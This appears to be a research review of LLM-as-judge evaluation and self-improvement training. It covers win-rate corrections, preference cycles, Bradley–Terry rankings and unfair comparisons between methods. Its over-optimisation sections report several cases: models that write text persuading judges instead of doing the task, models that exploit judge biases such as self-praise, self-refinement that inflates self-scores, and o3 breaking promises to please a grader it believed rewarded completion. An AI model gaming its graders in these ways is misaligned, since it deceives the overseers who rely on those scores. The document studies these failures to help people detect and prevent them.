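Hit rates can also depend on which models are involved. GPT-4o's estimated hit rates on SpyRL's stories, about 94% for SpyRL and 63% for its opponents, would give SpyRL a 66% win rate in an even match. But when GPT-4o compared the untrained models with themselves, their scores averaged only about 51.5%, so the hit rates from SpyRL's stories don't apply to that comparison.

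The most serious failures occur when researchers estimate hit rates on one model's outputs and apply them to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, then compared the marks with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under each method.

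| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Hit-rate correction, shared hit rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Hit-rate correction, separate hit rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's two hit rates added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Using the same hit rates for both models made an already wrong result much worse. Using separate rates for each model left the result too uncertain to use, and even prediction-powered inference overstated Gemma's lead.

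Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's hit rates for each model, with intervals for the difference between them. But a small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality didn't differ detectably between the two models, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

These experiments graded answers separately, but the same problem can affect win rates. A developer might estimate hit rates by comparing an early checkpoint with the starting model, then reuse them for a later checkpoint whose mistakes are harder to spot. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of such reuse on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using software tests to check the agents' work. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's hit rates increased the error in the comparison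 from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges also accepted more of the failed solutions when the agents were more capable.

Li shows that reusing old hit rates can cause large errors, because the formula divides the effect of any mismatch in hit rates by the sum of the old rates minus 1. If the old rates add up to 1.4, a mismatch that would shift the judge's score by 4 points shifts the corrected score by 10.

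Li's alternative is to label outputs from both current versions on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts help less here than in estimating one model's success rate, because the two versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, leaving fewer differences for the judge to detect. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

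## Can training raise a win rate without raising quality?

Training can raise a win rate without raising quality. After a small Llama model was trained against one judge, a different judge preferred its outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, although the outputs were built to persuade judges instead of doing the task. A milder version occurs in self-refinement, where the scores a model gives its own essays can rise while human readers see no improvement.

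The corrections in the previous section assume that a judge's mistakes stay the same. Training changes them, because the model tries many outputs and learns to repeat the ones that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the judge's score after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

### Tracking a second judge

Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of quality that plays no part in training. Human ratings would work, but researchers would need a great many of them at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" judges on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and recorded both judges'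 scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They optimised in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score was the reward. In best-of-n sampling, the model wrote n answers and the proxy picked one, so the model itself didn't change. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

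best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. Picking from more gives worse answers by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

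Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. The answers it scores highest are then partly good and partly lucky, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of quality, two thirds of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality can fall only if the proxy makes some other kind of error, such as overrating a type of bad answer that becomes common only under heavy optimisation.

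Collecting more preference labels helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the achievable gain rises by about 40%. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern closely. The distance a language model can safely move from its starting point also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with few labels should stop training early.

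### When the second judge is fooled too

Gao's design relies on the gold judge being hard to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where it wasn't. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores, then used those judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on general requests for up to 1,200 steps.

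With the Qwen3 judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the results matched Gao's. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

Other judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. With the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, the gold score rose along with the training score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. With the 1.7-billion version, the gold score still fell in the end. Judging by the two scores alone, reasoning judges would have seemed to solve the problem.

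Liu and colleagues then read 100 of the Llama model's outputs. In all of them, the model avoided the task and wrote text meant to convince the judge that its response was correct. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already warned it about outputs crafted to get a high score, and more specific warnings didn't help.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2, which uses different prompts, a different judge (GPT-4.1) and comparisons instead of scores. The table gives win rates with and without Arena-Hard's adjustment for style features such as length and formatting. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The first two rows show Llama-3.1-8B after training with a reasoning judge, which scored single answers in one case and compared pairs in the other.

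| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on scores | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

By these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was a better creative writer than Gemini 2.5. The style adjustment did little to prevent this, and it raised the first model's scores. Only the Llama models did this well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between the starting models explain why the trained Qwen models didn't.

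Agreement from a second judge is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If two judges were each fooled by a tenth of all possible tricks, one trick in a hundred would fool both with unrelated weaknesses, but one in ten would with identical weaknesses. The judges in this experiment were probably more alike than most, because the training judge had learned to imitate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model. A judge from an unrelated family might have rejected the outputs, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

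Gaming a judge doesn't require training. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same irrelevant reply to every question achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Agreement with the gold judge is a poor guide

Developers often choose a training judge by how well it agrees with a trusted judge on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues' results show that this agreement reveals little about what happens in training. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

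| Judge used in training | Agreement | Did the gold score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to imitate | 0.851 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Yes |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to over-optimisation. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01, but training with them produced opposite results. Agreement on a fixed set measures how well a judge evaluates ordinary answers, while training moves the model toward unusual ones.

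The "Yes" rows aren't successes either, given what the Llama outputs contained. A training judge that closely imitates the gold judge may also share its blind spots, so a model that learns to exploit the training judge would also learn to exploit the gold judge.

### Small biases that a benchmark can miss

A person would notice an output that avoids the task, but might not notice that a model has merely learned to praise its own answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases by deliberately adding a bias to a judge. The judge scored each answer normally, and answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, then got a bonus. The normal score served as the measure of quality.

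They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such set-ups, combining four biases with two kinds of task. In six of them, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the score with the bonus rose while the normal score stalled or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary training was then reinforcing it too. Models may therefore be quickest to exploit the biases that are hardest to separate from good writing.

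The table gives test results for the models trained on instruction-following tasks. WritingBench and Arena-Hard were outside the training task.

| Training | Instruction following | WritingBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
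| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself was the worst at following instructions but had the best Arena-Hard score. The differences in Arena-Hard scores are small and could be partly chance, but a developer who relied on that benchmark alone would have had no warning that the model followed instructions poorly. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores to some of the same features that the biased judge rewarded.

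The bonus was large, worth 0.5 on a scale where any score above 0.5 counted as success. The experiment shows how a model can exploit a bias, but not how often real judges have a bias this strong.

### Self-refinement and inflated scores

Over-optimisation can also happen without any training, because in self-refinement a model optimises its text against itself as judge.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times. In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three human raters also scored every version from 1 to 10, using the same criteria as the model. No rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so none could tell which came later.

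GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, which improved steadily by both sets of scores. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too high, but the human scores were still rising at the end.

The inflation seems to have come more from the shared conversation history than from poor judgment. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only the finished essay produced scores close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge and the humans was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer were given different numbers of earlier rounds. A developer can therefore reduce the inflation with little effort by scoring each draft in a new conversation. However, these were older models, and the fresh copy's scores had no influence on the revisions. If the writer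 had been revising to raise those scores, they might have drifted from the human ones too.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found similar inflation in translation, mathematics and a writing exercise that required certain words. It defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score. On translations from Yoruba, scored from −25 to 0, a human rater found no measurable improvement after ten rounds of revision, while self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. In one example, GPT-4 raised its score for a translation from −11 to a perfect 0 in two revisions, but the human score was −11 before and after.

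The procedure made some score inflation almost inevitable. The model kept a revision only if its own score went up, so it kept mistakenly high scores and discarded revisions that it had mistakenly scored low. Larger models had less self-bias, and accurate external feedback reduced it.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents reviewed and revised their own research. Revision raised their scores for ideas and experiments, by two to three points on average for two of the agents, but tended to leave scores for the written papers unchanged or lower. This suggests that self-refinement helps less with writing than with the work behind it, though it is not a case of score inflation.

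*ARISE* (2025), a system that writes survey papers, is a counterexample. Four experts scored five of its papers before and after revision, and the average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100. The experts used the same kind of detailed rubric that had guided the revisions, so part of the gain may come from fitting the text to the rubric. Human criticism does not guarantee improvement either. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), answers revised in response to critiques were most often rated "no further improvement needed", but the difference between conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.55).

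### Models that aim to please the grader

The models so far may have found high-scoring outputs by chance. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. As long as the grader rewarded good work, such a model would behave the same as one trying to do good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards or on what it believes company leaders prefer. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. If they behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader and the leaders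 must have caused the difference.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded.

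A model that adapts to the judge it expects could also get a high win rate from a new judge, if it could predict that judge's preferences. The experiments involved coding and honesty rather than stories, and o3 is far more capable than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in SERL and SpyRL. The experiments are more a reason for caution with larger models than an explanation of those results.

### Safeguards during training

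The simplest safeguard is to subtract a KL-divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent over-optimisation with non-reasoning judges.

**Replacing the judge with a game.** SpyRL replaces the separate judge with votes, but the voters in its story game judge craft and creativity by criteria much like GPT-4o's. A story can therefore avoid votes by having features that Qwen3 voters mistake for good writing, and GPT-4o may make the same mistake.

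SpyRL's stronger protection is that the voters keep training and are rewarded for spotting any trick that helps the spy escape. When Wang and colleagues froze the voters, the model gained 4.1 points on MATH-500 instead of 11.3, and nearly all of that gain came in the first 40 of 100 epochs. They ran this test only on mathematics. The game also can't correct voters who prefer one civilian's style to another's, because a vote for any civilian earns no reward.

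The best evidence that SpyRL avoided serious over-optimisation comes from measures that don't involve a language-model judge. Human raters preferred its stories, as the section on human agreement describes. Its summaries also scored higher on all five collections under ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference and was not part of the reward. For the smaller model, the score on government reports rose from 30.2 to 36.7. ROUGE-L is a crude measure, but training that only made summaries more appealing to the judge would be unlikely to raise it.

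**Rewarding consistency.** SERL's reward for consistent verdicts improved its writing, according to GPT-4o, but it can't protect against a trick that fools the judge every time. Liu and colleagues' comparison-trained Llama gives reason for concern, because its reward, like SERL's, was the share of comparisons a response won. Their judge was fixed and SERL's isn't, but SERL uses the same model as judge and writer, which could make shared mistakes more likely. SERL's published results also end after 48 training steps, while the Llama model trained on scores took at least 700 to learn its strategy. Even allowing for differences in what a step involves, SERL's steady gains are little evidence of what longer training would do.

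A stronger judge allows more useful training before over-optimisation begins. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy judges and more labels gave higher gold scores. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at greater length also led to higher gold scores, but the Llama model eventually won some of those scores by persuasion. A stronger judge may also make the eventual failure harder to detect, because the tricks that fool it are more likely to fool the judge in the final evaluation.

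Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by having people read the outputs, and human scores exposed the inflation in Pan and colleagues' essays. Neither study tested whether regular human checks during training would have prevented the problem, but checking for obvious tricks takes little work. If a trick appears in a tenth of outputs, someone who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting a gradual loss of quality takes far more work, because a reader has to compare many outputs from different stages of training without knowing which stage each came from.

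Each round of human reading should also use fresh prompts and outputs from the latest version of the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of cases in a small set of 15 code directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The paper also describes a self-improving system that gained points through a meaningless change that happened to suit the judge's phrasing. A developer who keeps checking the same few outputs could miss such a change.

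## Why is it hard to say which self-improvement method is better?

Few studies compare self-improvement methods with one another under the same conditions. Most report win rates against a baseline, which don't reliably show how two methods would do against each other, even when both win rates come from the same test. For example, SpyRL and Absolute Zero were both tested on summarizing a collection of chat conversations. Based on their win rates against their starting model, SpyRL's summaries should beat Absolute Zero's about 60% of the time, but when GPT-4o compared the two directly, SpyRL's win rate was 73%.

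### Preference cycles

Ranking models by their scores against one baseline assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a preference cycle, C beats A instead.

Cycles can arise even if every verdict is sensible. Suppose a judge ranks stories from three models, A, B and C, on three prompts. From best to worst, the rankings are A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. With B as the baseline, A has a win rate of 67% and C has 33%, so A looks best. With A as the baseline, C looks best, and with C as the baseline, B does.

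A judge's verdicts on a single prompt can also form a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, cycles occurred on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whichever models were compared. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

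Position bias caused many of these cycles, but some remained on instructions where GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders. Prompting the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions and judged each pair in both orders. Among 20 models, they found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The margins were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with the same model.

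Small inconsistencies like this were enough to change the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This measure is strict, since two neighboring models trading places counts as two disagreements. But the models that trade places are close in quality, and so, often, are models trained from the same starting model with rival self-improvement methods.

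Zarei and colleagues found far fewer cycles in their test on news summaries. They had 800 sets of three summaries for each combination of judge and prompt layout. They checked a set for a cycle only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of those sets contained a cycle, and four of the eight combinations had none.

The two results are compatible. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets passed the filter, which removed every set in which order had decided a verdict. The removed sets were probably the closest contests, where Xu and colleagues found the most cycles. Verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped are therefore nearly free of cycles, but the judge gives no such verdict for much of the data.

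### Comparing every model with every other

One remedy is a round robin, in which every model meets every other. No single baseline can then distort the ranking. (SERL's training uses a small round robin among the model's own responses. Ou and colleagues chose this partly because it still produces an ordering when the verdicts contain a cycle.)

With 20 models, a round robin takes 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a version with fewer pairings, based on Swiss-system chess tournaments. It uses the results so far to choose a new model's next opponent, always one of similar estimated strength. Adding a 20th model then takes 5 pairings instead of 19, and the resulting rankings were almost as good as those from the full round robin.

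Comparing models in a round robin instead of against a fixed baseline modestly raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, from 0.81 to 0.85, or from 0.95 to 0.96 with length control. Length control alone raised it from 0.81 to 0.95, so on this leaderboard the choice of baseline affected the correlation much less than the judge's preference for long answers did.

### The Bradley–Terry model

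A round robin produces a table of win rates, and the Bradley–Terry model turns that table into a ranking. It gives each competitor i one strength, β_i, and predicts that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger side's chance to 73%. To fit the model, a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

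The formula also predicts how often one model will beat another when the two have been compared only with a common opponent. If A beats C 75% of the time, its odds of beating C are 3 to 1, and if B beats C 67% of the time, its odds are 2 to 1. Dividing A's odds by B's gives odds of 3 to 2 that A beats B, so A should win 60% of the time.

We can test this with SpyRL's results, because Wang and colleagues compared every method with the starting model and also compared SpyRL directly with competing methods. The table shows the results for summaries written by the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged by GPT-4o.

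| Collection | SpyRL against starting model | Absolute Zero against starting model | SpyRL against Absolute Zero, predicted | SpyRL against Absolute Zero, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport (government reports) | 74.6% | 58.8% | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Multi-News (news) | 80.2% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| QMSum (meetings) | 68.4% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| VCSum (Chinese meetings) | 70.2% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 66.8% |
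| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 76.2% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 73.4% |

The prediction is close on government reports but almost 14 points too low on chat conversations. SpyRL also did better than predicted against R-Zero on all five collections, by 3 to 5 points. Across the ten comparisons, the prediction is too low by an average of 5.4 points. For the larger model, it is too low in nine of ten comparisons, by about 3 points on average.

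Part of the gap may come from the small offset described earlier, which gives the evaluated model about 51.7% against itself. The offset mostly cancels out of the prediction, which divides one score by another, but it remains in the direct result, where it would account for about 1.5 points of the gap.

Ties could explain more of the gap. If they earn half credit, they pull every score toward 50%, which makes the formula underestimate differences in strength. Suppose each SAMSum comparison ended in a tie on 40% of conversations. Applying the formula only to the decided cases and then adding the ties back raises the prediction from 59.6% to 66.7%. A tie rate of 46% would raise it to 73.0%, almost the reported figure, but SpyRL would then have lost to its starting model on fewer than 1% of conversations. Ties alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

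Chance is another possible cause. With 300 conversations per comparison, sampling error alone would typically make the result differ from the prediction by about 5 points, and SAMSum's gap is the largest of 20. But chance would not explain why nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

The remaining possibility is that one strength score isn't enough to describe each model. SpyRL and Absolute Zero may both fix the same obvious fault in the starting model's summaries, such as leaving out who said what. Both would then score well against the starting model, and other advantages of SpyRL's summaries would show only in the direct comparison. SpyRL beats Absolute Zero and both beat the starting model on every collection, so there is no preference cycle. Win rates against the starting model put the two methods in the right order but give the wrong size for the gap between them.

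The formula works better on stories. In eight comparisons of overall quality, its predictions are all within about 3 points of the actual figures, some too high and some too low. It also does fairly well on the results that Ou and colleagues report for larger models. Its ten predictions of SERL's win rates against five models, made from the starting model's results, are all within 5 points of the reported figures. But this accuracy depends on counting each tie as half a win. Under that rule, the formula predicts a win rate of 73.5% for SERL's stories against GPT-4o's, and the reported figure is 73.7%. If ties are dropped, it predicts 95.8%, but the actual figure is 83.5%.

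The Bradley–Terry model is therefore useful for summarizing results between models that have been compared directly, but relying on it instead of a direct comparison is risky. An error of 5 points is as large as many of the differences between self-improvement methods.

### Why SERL's 62.83% and SpyRL's 75.4% can't be ranked

SERL and SpyRL have not been tested against each other or against a common opponent. Their win rates of 62.83% and 75.4% look comparable because both papers report how often a trained Qwen3-8B beats the untrained one on summaries, with GPT-4o as judge, but the tests differ, as the table shows.

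| | SERL | SpyRL |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 3,000 news articles | Government reports |
| Test texts | 300 articles from the same news collection | Five collections, four of them new to the model |
| Could the judge call a tie? | No | Yes |
| Rule for a win | Same winner in both orders | Same winner in both orders, or one win and one tie |
| Untrained model against itself | Not reported | 51.8% |

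Changing how ties are counted could by itself close most of the gap. SERL tied with its starting model on 137 articles, and dropping those ties raises its win rate to 73.6%. On stories, where both papers use prompts from WritingPrompts, which method leads depends on how ties are counted. SERL's win rate is 61.5% if ties get half credit and 89.7% if they are dropped, while SpyRL's is 76.5%.

Win rates also vary with the kind of text. With the larger model, SpyRL's range from 68.5% on news to 79.5% on chat conversations. News is the closest match to SERL's test, and SpyRL's win rate there is less than 6 points higher than SERL's, before adjusting for ties.

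The starting models may also differ, although both papers call theirs Qwen3-8B. Qwen released each model in a base version and a version with assistant training. For the smaller model, Wang and colleagues name Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with assistant training, but the scores they report before self-improvement look more like those of base models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, their two starting models score 51.6% and 58.1%, while Chu and colleagues report 51.7% and 59.0% for the base versions. However, different test settings could produce such a close match by accident, and the writing experiments may have used different checkpoints from the reasoning experiments.

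If SpyRL started from base models, its high win rates would be less impressive, because a base model has more to gain from almost any training. J-Zero's results show how large such gains can be. Without knowing the exact checkpoint, a reader can't tell how much a 75% win rate exceeds what a competent assistant would already achieve.

### Weak rivals

Direct comparisons solve these problems only if they are fair to the rival method. SpyRL's main rivals were designed for tasks with checkable answers. R-Zero rewards the answer that most of a model's attempts agree on, which makes sense for an equation but not for a story, because every attempt will be different. Absolute Zero originally checked its answers by running code, and Wang and colleagues retrained it on mathematics. The models trained with these two methods had therefore probably not been trained on writing before they were tested on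 it.

SpyRL does badly under the same conditions. When trained on mathematics, it scored 40.9% on stories, below R-Zero (46.5% and 48.8% on the two sets of writing prompts) and Absolute Zero (54.0% and 55.2%). On summaries it averaged 43.5%, against 51.9% for R-Zero and 61.5% for Absolute Zero. SpyRL's lead when it trains on writing may therefore come partly from the training material, not just the spy game. A better comparison would be with a method that trains on the same writing prompts with a simpler reward, as Online-DPO does in the SERL study.

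The methods compared with SERL did train on writing, but without the supervised stage that normally comes first in Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding. Leaving it out gave every method the same data but made these two incomplete. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters. They reran Self-Rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training and a first stage of preference training, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.9% to 19.3% in one round, then fell to 18.2% in the next. The missing stage may therefore not be the main reason for Self-Rewarding's weak results in the SERL study, though the supervised training in the rerun may not have taught the model to grade, as the original stage did.

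Tuning can also favor the new method. Ou and colleagues ran each competing method with the settings its developers recommend, which those developers had chosen for other models. They had to lower SERL's learning rate to keep training stable on a smaller model. A competing method that needed a similar adjustment and didn't get it would look worse than it is.

Some methods also receive outside help that others don't. After two rounds, ARIES scored 45.0% when answering directly if an outside reward model picked its training data, and 28.4% without one. The 16.6-point difference comes from the reward model, which other researchers had trained, so only the version without it can be fairly compared with SERL or SpyRL, which use no outside judge.

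### R-Zero in two studies

R-Zero appears in two of these papers, with opposite results on writing. In the SpyRL study, it made Qwen3-4B's stories slightly worse than the starting model's. In Chu and colleagues' J-Zero study, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores from 6.22% to 11.38% on AlpacaEval 2, from 0.9% to 1.5% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, and from 20.8 to 24.6 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, another test of fiction.

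The AlpacaEval gain is larger than it looks. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, rose from 6.22% to 11.38%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that the later version would beat the earlier one 66% of the time. The formula is unreliable when win rates are this far from 50%, but it shows why gains against a strong baseline look small beside gains against the starting model.

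The obvious explanation for the conflict is that R-Zero can teach a base model to answer requests properly, which a model with assistant training can already do. If SpyRL started from a base model, this explanation fails, and the conflict must come from the tests or from how each team ran R-Zero. Either way, a claim that R-Zero improves or harms writing is incomplete unless it names the checkpoint.

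Chu and colleagues also tested G-Zero, which is a fairer choice of rival because its developers designed it for open-ended tasks. Such a rival isn't always stronger, though. With the smaller model, G-Zero scored 9.2% on AlpacaEval 2, less than R-Zero. With the larger model, the two methods were level.

### Unequal computation

Refinement raises ARIES's length-controlled win rate from 45.0% to 62.3%, but it takes four generations per question instead of one. Other methods could use four generations too, for example by writing four separate answers and picking the best.

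Generating four answers and picking the best might do well. If each answer had an independent 45% chance of beating the baseline's, at least one of the four would beat it 91% of the time. The actual gain would be much smaller, because answers from one model share many weaknesses and whoever picks the best will make mistakes. But a gain of only 17 points would match refinement.

Zeng and colleagues tried collecting training data from separate samples, but this produced a weaker model than collecting it through refinement. In their main results, however, no rival method is tested by generating several answers and keeping the best. Requiring every model to refine its answers would also be unfair, because refinement lowered the raw win rate of the model trained with Iterative DPO from 33.5% to 27.8%. Each method should be given the same budget, used in whatever way works best for that method.

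The methods also use different amounts of compute in training, which step counts don't show. For each prompt, SERL generates four responses and 24 verdicts, each verdict with its reasoning. A SpyRL game consists of five outputs and five votes, and a vote can be up to 2,000 tokens long. In both methods, judgments may make up most of the text a model generates during training.

Wang and colleagues paid outside judges to train the two rubric-based methods they compared with SpyRL, spending about $200 on scores from Qwen3.5-27B and $900 on scores from GPT-4o. SpyRL nearly tied with the GPT-4o version, which they present as a saving of $900. But SpyRL trained for twice as many iterations and also had to generate the votes, so a proper comparison would add the cost of that computation to SpyRL's total.

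### How many rounds?

Methods that train a model in rounds can peak at different times, and the best round can depend on the task. The table shows Meta-Rewarding's results after each round in the SERL study. The first two columns of scores give its win rates against the finished SERL model, and the last gives its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Summaries, against SERL | Stories, against SERL | AlpacaEval 2 |
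|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2% | 27.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.5% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 43.3% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 42.0% | 52.5% |

Meta-Rewarding peaked in the second round on summaries, the third on stories and the first on AlpacaEval 2. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would have understated its best result on at least two of the three tasks.

Self-Rewarding did best on AlpacaEval 2 in its first round, but it was still improving on summaries and stories when its training ended. Its win rate against SERL on stories rose from 26.5% to 38.3% to 44.8% over three rounds, and its win rate on summaries was also highest in the third round. SERL was still improving at its final step too, so a few more rounds could have narrowed or widened its lead on these two tasks.

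Chu and colleagues trained each method until its average score on either checkable or open-ended tasks began to fall, then kept the previous checkpoint. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in round two, while J-Zero was still improving in round ten. A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge kept pace with the full version for about three rounds and then leveled off.

This rule treats all the methods alike, but it has two weaknesses. It uses the benchmark scores to choose the checkpoint, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance, and a method that runs longer has more chances to produce one. It also stops at the first drop in score. Applied to Meta-Rewarding's stories, it would have ended training after round one and missed the large improvement in round three.

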